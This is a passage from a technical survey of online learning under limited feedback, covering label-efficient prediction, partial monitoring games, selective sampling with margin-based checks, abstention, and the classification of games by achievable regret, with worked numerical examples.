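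This result guarantees little for sequences of practical length. With logarithms to base 2, log T × log log T is about 86 for a million decisions and 147 for a billion. With 86 checks, the bound on the average regret is still 25% of all decisions. To lower the bound to 1%, the service needs about 55,000 checks, whether it makes a million decisions or a billion.

### When the losses vary little

The lower bound relies on noisy losses. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, showed how much easier the problem becomes when there is less noise. They measure noise by the quadratic variation Q, which is the sum, over all rules and rounds, of the squared difference between a rule's loss in that round and its average loss over the whole sequence. When each prediction is either right or wrong, a rule adds little to Q if it is almost always right or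 almost always wrong.

Their method estimates each rule's average loss from a small random sample of past checks and uses the estimate as a forecast of the next loss. A check then changes the weights only to the extent that the loss differs from the forecast. The resulting regret bound is √(2QT ln N / m), which is the earlier bound with one factor of T replaced by Q. In the running example, if each of the 16 rules is wrong about once in 1,600 requests, Q is about 10,000, and 10,000 checks give a bound of about 2,355 instead of 23,500.

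Mitra and Gopalan also prove a lower bound. If Q can be as large as αTN, where α is at most 1/4, every learner has an expected regret of at least 0.36 × T × √(α ln(N − 1)/m) on some sequence, provided m and α are not too small. At α = 1/4, which allows any sequence, this is about 2,960 in the running example, or about twice the figure from the single biased coin and an eighth of the upper bound of 23,500. At α = 1/16 the lower bound is half as large. The upper and lower bounds depend on Q and m in the same way but differ by a factor of order √N, and the paper leaves open which is closer to the best achievable regret.

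### Putting a price on each check

So far the number of checks has been a fixed budget. Often a company can buy as many as it likes, and the question is how many are worth buying. Let c be the price of one check, measured in the same units as the loss, so that c = 1 means a check costs as much as one error of the worst kind. The total cost is then at most

cm + T × √(2 ln N / m)

The first term rises with m and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

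m = (T² ln N / (2c²))^(1/3)

At this point the amount spent on checks is cm and the regret bound is 2cm, so the total is 3cm. The total is proportional to T^(2/3) because m is.

For a million outputs, 16 rules and c = 1, the best number of checks is about 11,150. The regret bound is then 22,300, and adding the cost of the checks gives a total of about 33,450. If each check cost eight times as much, the best number of checks would fall to a quarter and the total would double. With a billion outputs, the best number is about 1,115,000. This is a hundred times as many checks for a thousand times as many outputs, so the share of outputs checked falls from 1.1% to 0.11%.

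These numbers minimize an upper bound, and the true regret may be smaller, in which case fewer checks would be enough. But the exponent doesn't depend on the constants. With the lower bound of 0.14 × T/√m in place of the upper one, the total is at least 5,100 for any number of checks the learner fixes in advance, and this minimum also grows as T^(2/3). Mitra and Gopalan describe a closely related game in which one action reveals everything but causes a loss each time the learner plays it, and note that regret in such games is in general of order T^(2/3).

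If one rule is perfect, the same calculation gives a much lower total. The number of errors, including those on checked outputs, is at most (T log₂ N)/m. This bound falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m because a single error rules out a candidate, whereas telling which of two imperfect rules is better takes many observations. Adding c for each check and minimizing over m gives a total of 2√(cT log₂ N), which is 4,000 in the running example, with 2,000 checks. The total grows with the square root of T, as in apple tasting. A bound by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi covers the cases in between. If the best rule makes few errors in total, the regret falls nearly as fast as 1/m, and the rate slows to 1/√m as that rule's errors become more common.

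## Partial monitoring: one framework for limited feedback (1999–2006)

Apple tasting, label-efficient prediction and bandits each had their own algorithm and proof, but they differ only in the loss from each action and in what the learner sees after taking it. Partial monitoring represents the losses and the observations as two tables of numbers, so a single algorithm can handle every problem that fits this form.

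A partial monitoring game has N actions for the learner and M possible outcomes. The loss matrix L gives the loss of each action (row) under each outcome (column). The signal matrix H has the same layout and gives what the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices in advance. In each round, the opponent secretly picks a column and the learner picks a row. The learner suffers the loss in L but sees only the entry in H, which may not reveal the outcome or even the learner's own loss. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action.

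### Four problems as matrices

Apple tasting has two actions and two outcomes:

| | Loss, bad item | Loss, good item | Signal, bad item | Signal, good item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rows of L are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the rows of H are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The signal after a rejection is always 1, so it carries no information. The learner knows which action it took, so it can't confuse this 1 with the 1 it receives after accepting a good item.

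The same matrices describe a factory that can find out whether an item is defective only by destroying it, an example from Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss* (2000). Testing an item corresponds to accepting an apple, and causes a loss if the item was sound. Shipping a defective item also causes a loss, but the factory doesn't see it.

For label-efficient prediction, the matrices have no room for a budget, so a check has a price instead. In the simplest version the learner can answer a yes/no question or give up the round to see the right answer, which costs as much as an error:

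| | Loss, "yes" is right | Loss, "no" is right | Signal, "yes" is right | Signal, "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer "yes" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer "no" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a bandit problem the learner sees its own loss, so H is the same matrix as L. With two slot machines that either pay or don't, there are four outcomes, one for each combination. Both matrices have the rows (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

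A shop that posts prices faces a less familiar kind of feedback. Suppose it can charge $1, $2 or $3, and each customer has a secret limit of $1, $2 or $3. If the customer buys, the shop loses half a unit for every dollar that he would have paid on top. If he doesn't buy, it loses a full unit. It sees only whether he bought (1) or not (0):

| | Loss, limit $1 | Loss, limit $2 | Loss, limit $3 | Signal, limit $1 | Signal, limit $2 | Signal, limit $3 |
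|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge $1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge $2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge $3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After selling at $1, the shop doesn't know whether it lost nothing or a full unit. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer began their research with a similar problem, in which a server must choose how fast to send data over a link whose capacity keeps changing. The server finds out only whether it caused congestion, not how much more the link could have carried.

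### Rustichini's weaker benchmark

Some games give the learner too little information to compete with the best action. Suppose a greenhouse's control system must open or close the vents each day before the weather is known. Closed vents cause a loss on hot days, and open vents cause a loss on cold days. The system's only feedback comes from a faulty sensor that shows whether the temperature left the safe range, but not in which direction. The rows of L, for normal, cold and hot days, are (0, 0, 1) for closed vents and (0, 1, 0) for open ones. Both rows of H are (0, 1, 1).

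If the temperature leaves the safe range on 20% of days, the system will learn that figure but not whether those days were hot or cold. If they were all cold, keeping the vents closed would have caused no loss, but the system couldn't have known that. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* describes matching the best action in hindsight as too strict a requirement for games like this one.

*Minimizing Regret* (Rustichini, 1998), published in a journal in 1999, uses a benchmark that accounts for the missing information. The benchmark is the lowest average loss the learner could guarantee, perhaps by randomizing, if it knew in advance how often each signal would occur under each action but nothing else about the outcomes. In the greenhouse, this is 10% per day. Always closing the vents could lose 20%, and so could always opening them, but deciding by a fair coin toss each day loses 10% on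 average, however the bad days divide into hot and cold.

Rustichini proved that in every finite game, even one with random signals, some strategy brings the average loss down to this benchmark in the long run. When the signals contain enough information about the losses, the benchmark equals the loss of the best action in hindsight, so the theorem gives ordinary Hannan consistency. Lattimore and Szepesvári credit him with introducing finite partial monitoring, but Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári credit Piccolboni and Schindelhauer in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* (2012).

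The theorem doesn't provide a usable algorithm because its proof relies on abstract results about which average payoffs a player can force in a repeated game. Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz, in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*, later found efficient algorithms that reach the same benchmark. When the signals aren't random, the regret against this benchmark grows at most as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For random signals that depend on both the action and the outcome, their bound is about T^(4/5), and they did not know whether a much lower one was possible.

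### Recovering losses from signals

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer kept the stricter comparison with the best single action and asked which games allow a learner to meet it. Their answer depends on whether the learner can reconstruct the losses from the signals. In its basic form, the condition is that there is a matrix K with

L = KH

Each row of K gives one weight per action. Multiplying each action's signal by its weight and adding the products gives the loss of the action that the row represents, whatever the outcome. The learner takes only one action per round, so it doesn't see all these signals at once, but it can sample each of them over many rounds and estimate the loss from their averages.

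For apple tasting, K has the rows (0, 1) and (1, −1). The first row means that the loss of rejecting an item equals the signal from accepting it, which is 1 for a good item and 0 for a bad one. The second row means that the loss of accepting equals the signal from rejecting minus the signal from accepting:

(1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0)

The signal from rejecting serves only as a constant 1. All the information comes from accepted items, including the information about what rejections cost.

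In the label-efficient game, the loss of answering "yes" equals the signal from a check, (0, 1). The loss of answering "no" is the constant signal (1, 1) minus the signal from a check. The loss of a check is always 1, so it equals the constant signal. The rows of K, in the table's order of actions, are (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0).

For posted prices, the loss of charging $1 is half the signal at $2 plus half the signal at $3:

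½ × (0, 1, 1) + ½ × (0, 0, 1) = (0, ½, 1)

This makes sense because the shop loses half a unit for each higher price that the customer would also have accepted. A shop that always charges $1 sells to everyone and never finds out what this costs. To find out, it must sometimes charge more and risk losing a sale. In a bandit problem the signals are already the losses, so K copies them.

Whether L = KH has a solution K depends on which numbers stand for the signals. If the signal after rejecting an apple were 0 instead of 1, the rows of H would be (0, 0) and (0, 1). No combination of these gives (1, 0), so no K would exist, although the learner would know as much as before. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer removed this dependence by splitting each action into copies, one for each signal it can produce. A copy's entry in H is 1 if the action produces its signal and 0 otherwise. Accepting an apple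 then gives the rows (1, 0) for "saw a bad item" and (0, 1) for "saw a good item", from which the learner can reconstruct any loss in the game.

They also noticed that regret depends only on the differences between losses. If a late delivery costs the shop the same at every price, the shop doesn't need to know which deliveries were late. Bartók and colleagues combine the two ideas in a form of the condition they call global observability, which requires the difference between the losses of every pair of actions to be a combination of these 0/1 rows.

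If an action is never the best one and the learner can't estimate its loss, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer replace that loss with a constant equal to the worst value in its part of L. They keep the action because its signals may be indispensable. In the label-efficient game, for example, checking is never better than both answers, but a learner that couldn't check would learn nothing.

### When the signals are not enough

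The greenhouse fails the condition. The 0/1 rows are (1, 0, 0) for a normal day and (0, 1, 1) for a day outside the safe range, so any combination of them assigns the same number to cold and hot days. But the difference between the losses of closed and open vents is (0, −1, 1), which assigns opposite numbers to cold and hot days.

A learner in such a game can't avoid regret proportional to T, for the same reason as a learner with no feedback at all. Suppose 80% of days are normal, and the rest are either 15% cold and 5% hot or 5% cold and 15% hot. The signals look the same in both climates, and the control system's average losses in the two add up to 20% per day. Its average loss is therefore at least 10% per day in one of them. The best action in that climate loses 5% per day, so the system's expected regret there is at least 50,000 in a million rounds.

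Piccolboni and Schindelhauer prove that every game without the condition contains a pair of climates like this. They start from a mixture of outcomes under which two actions are equally good (here, 10% cold and 10% hot). Because the condition fails, they can choose the two actions so that some small shift in the mixture changes the difference between their losses but not how often any signal occurs. This shift makes one action better, and the opposite shift makes the other better.

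The conference version by Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2001) divides finite games into two cases. Either some algorithm has regret of at most order T^(3/4) × √(ln T), or some sequence forces regret proportional to T on any algorithm with probability at least 1/2. The best achievable regret in a finite game therefore cannot grow like T^0.9, for example.

### The forecaster

The algorithm for games that satisfy the condition is a form of exponential weights. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer called theirs FeedExp3, after the bandit algorithm Exp3. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2006), in *Regret Minimization Under Partial Monitoring*, analyzed a closely related forecaster and lowered the bound to order T^(2/3). With a fixed learning rate η and exploration rate γ, it starts by giving every action a weight of 1 and does the following in each round:

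1. It gives each action a probability of (1 − γ) × (its share of the total weight) + γ/N.
2. It draws an action a with these probabilities, takes it and sees a signal h.
3. For every action i, including those it didn't take, it estimates the loss as k(i, a) × h / p(a). Here k(i, a) is the entry of K for actions i and a, and p(a) is the probability with which it drew a.
4. It multiplies the weight of each action i by exp(−η × estimated loss of i).

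As in ordinary importance weighting, dividing by p(a) makes the estimate unbiased. Its expected value is the sum over all actions a of k(i, a) times the signal of a, which equals the loss of i because L = KH.

In a single round, though, the estimate can be very different from the actual loss. Suppose the forecaster in apple tasting accepts with probability 0.1. After a rejection, it estimates the loss of accepting at 1/0.9, or about 1.11, whether the item was good or bad. After accepting a good item, it estimates the loss of accepting at −10 and that of rejecting at 10. After accepting a bad item, it estimates both losses at 0, even though it has just seen that accepting was an error. The estimates are still correct on average. The estimated loss of accepting averages 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 on a bad item and 0.9 × 1.11 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 on a good one.

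As in Exp3, exploration limits how large these numbers can become. If the signals lie between 0 and 1 and no entry of K is larger than k in size, no estimate exceeds kN/γ in size. The proof for exponential weights then gives, except for very short sequences,

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT × k²N²/γ + γT

The first two terms are again the price of starting out ignorant and the price of reacting to noise. The third is the price of exploring, since the forecaster picks an action without regard to its weights in a fraction γ of the rounds and each such pick costs at most 1. More exploration raises the third term and lowers the second. With the best choice of η, the sum is smallest at γ = (k²N² ln N / T)^(1/3), where it equals

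3 × (k²N² ln N)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

In the label-efficient game, N is 3 and k is 1. Over a million rounds, the forecaster explores in about 2.1% of them, and the bound is about 64,000, or 6.4% of the rounds. Over a billion rounds, it explores in 0.21% of them, and the bound falls to 0.64% of the rounds.

The exponent depends on how the analysis bounds the squared estimates. An estimate can be as large as kN/γ, and its square as large as k²N²/γ², but such large estimates are as rare here as with random checks. The average square is therefore only of order 1/γ, which gives T^(2/3). An analysis that assumed the largest square in every round would have γ² instead of γ in the second term, and the best choice of γ would then give T^(3/4). For a million rounds, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 31,600.

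These bounds compare the forecaster with the best fixed action, such as always charging $2. In most of the earlier examples, the comparison was with candidate rules, which give different answers to different inputs. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer say that their upper bound also holds for comparisons with a finite set of such rules. Their proof that the other games are hopeless doesn't directly extend to this setting, so they left open whether the algorithm would still succeed whenever success is possible.

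### Why T to the 2/3 is the limit in general

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer had also asked whether every learnable game allows regret as low as in the bandit problem, where it grows as √T. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz showed that some do not, since no algorithm can guarantee regret below order T^(2/3) in the label-efficient game.

The argument again uses a biased coin. Suppose "yes" is right with probability 51% or 49%, and the learner doesn't know which. One answer is wrong 2 percentage points more often than the other. The learner gets no information from answering, so it can find out which answer is better only by checking, and each check adds about half a unit more loss than an answer would.

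A learner that never checks has to guess, and over a million rounds it loses 10,000 on average compared with the better answer. To become confident about which answer is better, it needs thousands of checks, which add thousands of units to its loss. If the probabilities were 60% and 40%, around a hundred checks would usually be enough, for a loss of about 50. If they were 50.1% and 49.9%, the learner could skip the checks and lose only 1,000 by guessing.

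In general, let the probabilities be 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² checks, and failing to do so adds a loss on the order of εT. These two quantities are equal when ε is about T^(−1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3). The trade-off is the same as when a company buys checks at a fixed price, so the exponent is the same.

The argument fails for two slot machines that lose 51% and 49% of the time. A gambler learns about a machine by playing it, and playing the worse one raises his chance of losing by only 2 percentage points per round. Ten thousand plays of it add 200 units to his expected loss, whereas ten thousand checks in the label-efficient game add about 5,000. Because learning adds so much less loss here, an opponent does best with a smaller bias, of order 1/√T, and the regret is only of order √T.

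The general forecaster guarantees only T^(2/3) regret in the bandit problem too, so its bound can be far above what a better algorithm achieves. The matrices alone determine whether a game is more like the bandit problem or the label-efficient game, but the condition L = KH holds for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz left open which games permit regret below T^(2/3). Bartók and colleagues report that later work settled this question.

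## Selective sampling: choosing which items to check (from 2003)

In the label-efficient game all rounds look alike, so the learner can only decide how often to check. In practice it sees each item before deciding whether to check it, and some items are more doubtful than others. In selective sampling, the learner checks mainly the items it is unsure about, because it learns little from confirming what it already knew. Atlas, Cohn and Ladner trained neural networks this way in 1990. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, in which several classifiers that fit the past data vote on a new item and the learner checks the label if they disagree. Helmbold and Panizza's 1997 method applies the same idea to online learning by checking close votes more often, but it assumes that one of the candidate rules is always right.

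### Checking near the borderline

A linear classifier such as the Perceptron computes a total for each item, called the margin. Its sign gives the answer, and its size shows how far the item is from the borderline. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, analyze a Perceptron that checks each item with probability

b / (b + |margin|)

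Sculley tested this rule on one-sided feedback. With b = 1, the learner checks an item with margin 0.1 about 91% of the time and an item with margin 4 only 20% of the time. If a check reveals an error, the learner adds the item's features to its weights when the right answer was "yes" and subtracts them when it was "no".

Suppose that some linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 gets every item right with a margin of at least γ, and that no item's feature vector is longer than 1. Then the expected number of errors, including those on unchecked items, is at most

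(2b + 1)² / (8bγ²)

however long the sequence is. For γ = 0.1 and b = 1 this is 112.5. For b = 1/2 it is 1/γ² = 100, which is also the classical bound for a Perceptron that checks everything. If no classifier is perfect, the bound grows by (1 + 1/(2b)) × L/γ, where L adds up the amounts by which the reference classifier falls short of the margin γ.

The learner can skip most of the checks on confident answers without a worse guarantee. The proof follows the squared distance between the learner's weights and a scaled-up copy of the good classifier. With b = 1 and γ = 0.1, the copy has length 15, so the squared distance starts at 225. Each error that the learner checks reduces it by at least 2 × (1 + |margin|), which is 2.2 at margin 0.1 and 10 at margin 4. The reduction is larger for confident errors because the weights were further off. The learner checks 91% of errors at margin 0.1 but only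 20% at margin 4, so on average every error, checked or not, reduces the squared distance by at least 2. Since the squared distance can't fall below zero, the learner makes at most 225/2 = 112.5 errors on average. The proof makes up for the skipped checks with the extra progress from confident errors, which the usual Perceptron proof leaves out.

The theorem limits the errors but not the number of checks, which depends on how large the margins are. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues measured the number of checks on 40,000 Reuters news stories, with a separate yes/no question for each of the 50 most common categories. At seven checking rates between 29% and 72%, margin-based checks gave clearly better classifiers than random checks, especially at the low rates. The saving was limited, since the learner still checked 60% of the stories with b = 1 and 29% with b = 0.25. A version that sets b automatically,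 raising it as the learner makes more corrections, did slightly worse.

Other rules replace the coin toss with a cutoff and check exactly those items whose margin is below it. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, computed how this cutoff should change over time. They assume that a perfect linear classifier exists and that the items are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. A check replaces the prediction, so a checked item can't cause an error. When the penalty is 1 for an error and less than 1/2 for a check, the schedule that minimizes the total penalty checks items near the borderline and makes more of its checks early, when a correction benefits many later decisions. When only the final accuracy matters and the number of checks is fixed, the best schedule they found also skips the items closest to the borderline. This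 is probably because their learner corrects its weights in proportion to the margin, so an error very close to the borderline barely changes them. They also show that for two-layer networks, checking items with a small output margin is not always the best choice.

### Separating doubt from noise

A margin may be large because the learner has seen a lot of evidence or because its weights happen to be large. Confidence-based rules therefore keep a separate estimate of how much evidence the learner has. Their analysis allows an opponent to choose the items but assumes that the answers are random. An unknown linear classifier gives each item a margin μ between −1 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" with probability (1 + μ)/2.

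*Robust bounds for classification via selective sampling* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona, 2009) introduced the BBQ rule, which decides whether to check an item based on how many similar items the learner has already checked, regardless of the predicted answer. Suppose the items come in ten kinds that share no features. In round t, the learner checks an item if it has checked fewer than about t^κ of that kind so far, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. With κ = 1/2, it makes about 1,000 checks of each kind in a million rounds, or 10,000 in all, provided every kind keeps appearing.

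This uses as many checks on easy kinds of items as on hard ones. Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan's 2012 rule also uses the predicted margin, and stops checking once the estimated margin differs from zero by more than its uncertainty. If "yes" is right for 60% of the items of some kind, about 700 checks reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion to one in a million, compared with about 70,000 checks if "yes" is right for 51%.

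As with the biased coins earlier, an item with margin μ needs on the order of 1/μ² checks, and a wrong answer on it costs only |μ| more than the right one. Let T(ε) be the number of items whose true margin is smaller than ε. For a fixed number of features, and ignoring logarithms, this gives

regret of order ε × T(ε) + 1/ε
checks of order T(ε) + 1/ε²

for every ε. If no item has a margin below 0.2, T(0.2) is zero, and both quantities grow only logarithmically with T. If most items lie extremely close to the borderline, the regret can be of order √T and the learner may check nearly everything.

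A common assumption for the cases in between is that the share of items with a margin below ε is at most ε^α for some α. The two terms in each line then balance at ε = T^(−1/(2+α)), and the regret is of order T^(1/(2+α)) with T^(2/(2+α)) checks. For α = 2, the regret is of order T^(1/4) with √T checks. Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling*, prove that if α is above about 0.73, a selective learner of this type improves its accuracy faster with each label than a learner that checks every item. The advantage becomes exponential as α grows and hardly any items lie near the borderline.

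All of this depends on the noise assumption. If no linear classifier describes the probabilities, the learner can become certain of something false.

### The same guarantee as full checking

Castro and colleagues returned to the original problem, with N arbitrary rules, no perfect rule and no assumption about the sequence. Their learner uses exponential weights with the importance-weighted update. Let A be the share of the total weight held by the rules that answer "yes". The learner answers "yes" with probability A and checks with probability

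q = 4A(1 − A) + η/3

or with probability 1 if this number is larger than 1. In the running example, with 16 rules, a million outputs and η = 0.0047, the probabilities are:

| Split of the weight | Probability of a check |
|---|---|
| 50% – 50% | 100% |
| 90% – 10% | 36% |
| 99% – 1% | 4.1% |
| 99.9% – 0.1% | 0.56% |
| All rules agree | 0.16% |

The formula comes from a loose bound in the standard proof. The proof includes a term for reacting to noise in each round, which is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the rules' losses, with each rule counted by its weight. For yes/no questions this variance is A(1 − A), which is at most 1/4. The proof uses 1/4 in every round, so the term becomes η²/8. When the learner checks only with probability q, the term rises to η²A(1 − A)/(2q). Setting this equal to η²/8 gives q = 4A(1 − A). The further the vote is from the even split that the proof assumes,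 the more checks the learner can skip. The extra η/3 covers the error in the approximation.

The bound on the expected regret is therefore the same as if the learner checked every output. In the running example, it is 1,177 extra errors. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for a fixed number of checks, because the number of checks here isn't fixed. An opponent who keeps the weight evenly divided makes the learner check almost everything.

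How many checks the learner saves depends on whether one rule stands out. Suppose that in every round the best rule's expected loss is lower than that of every other rule by at least Δ. Castro and colleagues prove that the expected number of checks is then at most

(50/(ηΔ²)) × ln(N ln T / η) + 3ηT + 1

With the usual learning rate, proportional to 1/√T, this is of order √T/Δ², ignoring logarithms. At such a low learning rate, the best rule needs on the order of √T rounds to collect nearly all the weight, and until then the learner may check every output. Afterwards the probability of a check is at most 4η/3, or 0.63% in the running example, so the number of later checks also grows as √T. The best rule may even be the worst for a while at the start, as long as its average lead reaches Δ early enough.

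The constants make the theorem weak for moderate numbers of rounds. With Δ = 0.5, a very large lead, the bound is 471,000 checks in a million rounds and 20 million, or 2%, in a billion. With a more realistic lead of Δ = 0.1, the bound exceeds a million checks in a million rounds and is still about half of all outputs in a billion.

The simulations suggest that the learner does far better than this. Castro and colleagues drew 50,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner had to give a yes/no answer for each. It had 225 rules, each of which answered "yes" to numbers above a cutoff, and the cutoffs were evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The best cutoff was 1/2, but the correct answers were noisy, especially near that point. In the harder of two versions, even the best rule was wrong 37.5% of the time. The researchers ran each version 500 times and compared the learner with one that checked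 everything.

In both versions, the selective learner's average regret was only slightly higher than that of the learner with full checking. In Castro and colleagues' plots, both learners end with a regret of at most about 200, compared with a worst-case bound of 368. The selective learner made at most about 8,000 checks, or 16% of the rounds, and considerably fewer in the easier version. The η/3 term, 0.98% here, accounted for about 490 of the checks.

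The theorem can't explain this saving. Neighbouring cutoffs give the same answer for nearly every number, so in the harder version the best rule's lead over the next one is only about 0.00001, and the bound is far above 50,000. The learner saves checks anyway because it doesn't need to tell neighbouring cutoffs apart. Once the weight is concentrated on cutoffs close to 1/2, they disagree only about numbers close to 1/2.

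Regret also fell faster with the number of checks than the theory guarantees. In the easier version, the average regret per decision fell roughly as the number of checks to the power −1.5, compared with −0.75 under full checking. Ten times as many checks would therefore reduce it by a factor of about 32 instead of 5.6. The faster rate matches the best possible for a learner that may pick its own items, although this learner had to take items as they came and did not know how noisy the answers were. Castro and colleagues have not proved that the learner achieves this rate. The result comes from a single artificial problem with one feature and independent rounds, so it may not hold for sequences that change over time.

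### Declining to answer

All of these methods use the most checks on items whose right answer is close to random. A learner that checks whenever it is unsure can keep checking such items indefinitely. If the answers to 5% of a million requests are pure chance, a learner that always checks doubtful items uses 50,000 checks on them and learns nothing useful. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, calls this noise-seeking and avoids it by letting the learner abstain.

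Abstaining incurs a loss of 1/2 − γ, slightly less than the expected loss of a random guess, where γ might be 0.01. The learner is still compared with the best classifier that always answers. Suppose that "yes" is right for 50.5% of items of some kind. The best classifier is wrong on 49.5% of them, while abstaining incurs a loss of 0.49 each time, so a learner that abstains on these items does no worse. It therefore doesn't have to find out whether "yes" is right more than half the time. It only has to estimate the probability to within about γ, which takes on the order of 1/γ² = 10,000 checks (ignoring logarithmic factors), however accurate the final classifier must be. Without abstention, an excess error of at most ε could take 1/ε² checks, which is 100 million for ε = 0.0001.

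This example has only one kind of item. For the general case, Zhu gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the benchmark using a number of labels that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). Making at most about one extra error in T later decisions requires ε = 1/T, so the number of labels grows as a power of ln T. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy had shown in 2021 that such savings are possible, but no one knew how to run their method efficiently. Zhu's algorithm, from joint work with Nowak, only requires solving a series of weighted least-squares problems.

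The result holds even if many items lie near the borderline, but it makes other assumptions. The items must be independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner must start with a set of functions, one of which gives the true probability of "yes" for every item, and the set can't be too complex (linear functions of a fixed number of features are allowed). Someone must also be willing to decide the items on which the learner abstains, and each abstention must count as a loss only slightly smaller than the expected loss from a guess. If the burden of a human decision is much greater than this, the saving in labels may not justify it. The algorithm limits that burden by abstaining only on items for which "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely.

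*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) limits the error rate instead of penalizing each error. For each item, the learner either predicts the label or requests it. It must, with high probability, keep its error rate below a set level throughout the sequence while requesting as few labels as possible.

### What a confident learner misses

Selective sampling works when the learner has low confidence on the items it gets wrong. Suppose a Perceptron sorts a million support tickets into urgent and not urgent, and checks a ticket only if its margin is between −1 and 1. Ten thousand of the tickets report the same billing fault and are all urgent, but the early tickets led the learner to give each of them a margin of −4. It never checks any of them, so it gets all 10,000 wrong. The screening system in apple tasting that kept rejecting good applications had the same problem.

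A floor of random checks solves this. Let the learner also check each confident answer with probability q. If the feature vector of these tickets has length 1 and no other ticket affects their margin, each error that a check finds raises the margin by 1. After three such finds the margin is −1, and the learner checks these tickets anyway. It therefore makes about 3/q errors before it recovers, at a price of up to 1,000,000 × q additional checks:

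| Floor | Additional checks | Errors on billing tickets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 9,800 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 300 |

If a check counts as much as an error, the total of 1,000,000 × q + 3/q is lowest at q = 0.17%, which gives about 1,730 checks and as many errors. The trade-off is the same as in apple tasting, with 3 in place of M−. Even with the floor, the learner can miss rare kinds of ticket. At 0.1%, it has a 90% chance of never checking a kind that appears only 100 times.

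Under the rule b/(b + |margin|), the probability of checking a ticket never reaches zero. With b = 1, the learner would correct its predictions on the billing tickets after about 15 errors. But if it also gives most ordinary tickets a margin of about 4, it checks a fifth of those, or nearly 200,000.

In Castro and colleagues' formula, the floor on the checking probability is η/3, which requires about 1,570 checks in the running example. The floor protects the learner when one rule has nearly all the weight and then starts to fail. An error found at the floor probability counts 3/η times, so every rule that made the error loses 95% of its weight, and the weight moves quickly to rules that were right.

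This doesn't help if all 16 rules are wrong about the billing tickets. The regret on those tickets is zero because no rule does better, and when all the rules agree, the regret bound holds even if the probability of a check is zero. The service still sends out 10,000 wrong answers. With the η/3 floor, the reviewer would see about 16 of them, which is probably enough for someone to notice the pattern and write a new rule. A reviewer who sees only doubtful cases, such as language-model outputs that a system flags as uncertain, would see none of them.

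## Which games can be learned, and how fast: the classification (2010–2019)

The 2006 forecaster of Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz guarantees regret of order T^(2/3) in every learnable partial monitoring game, but they left open which games allow less. The full answer took until 2018. Every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes, whose names come from Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári (2010), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*:

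| Class | Lowest regret a learner can guarantee | In a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | order √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | order T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | order T | 1,000,000 |

The class depends on how much extra loss the learner must accept to get the information it needs.

### An audit game

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, illustrate the classes with a spam filter that can answer "don't know" at a price. The same game describes a service that produces good and bad outputs and can release each one, withhold it, or send it to a reviewer. Releasing a bad output causes a loss of 1, and so does withholding a good one. A check costs c, which replaces the loss from a possible error because the reviewer decides what happens to the output:

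| | Loss, bad output | Loss, good output | Signal, bad output | Signal, good output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Withhold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check | c | c | 1 | 2 |

Let b be the share of bad outputs in the whole sequence. Always releasing loses an average of b per output, always withholding loses 1 − b, and always checking loses c. If c = 0.2, releasing is best when at most 20% of outputs are bad, withholding when at least 80% are, and checking in between.

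An action's cell is the set of outcome frequencies for which that action is best. Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border. With c = 0.2, the cells of release and check meet at 20%, and those of check and withhold meet at 80%, so both pairs are neighbours. Release and withhold are not neighbours because check's cell lies between theirs.

The price of a check determines the cells and, with them, the class:

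| Price of a check | Release is best | Check is best | Withhold is best | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at 0% bad | always | at 100% bad | trivial |
| 0.2 | 0–20% | 20–80% | 80–100% | easy |
| 0.5 | 0–50% | only at 50% | 50–100% | easy |
| 0.6 | 0–50% | never | 50–100% | hard |

The first row is trivial because a learner that always checks for free never loses anything.

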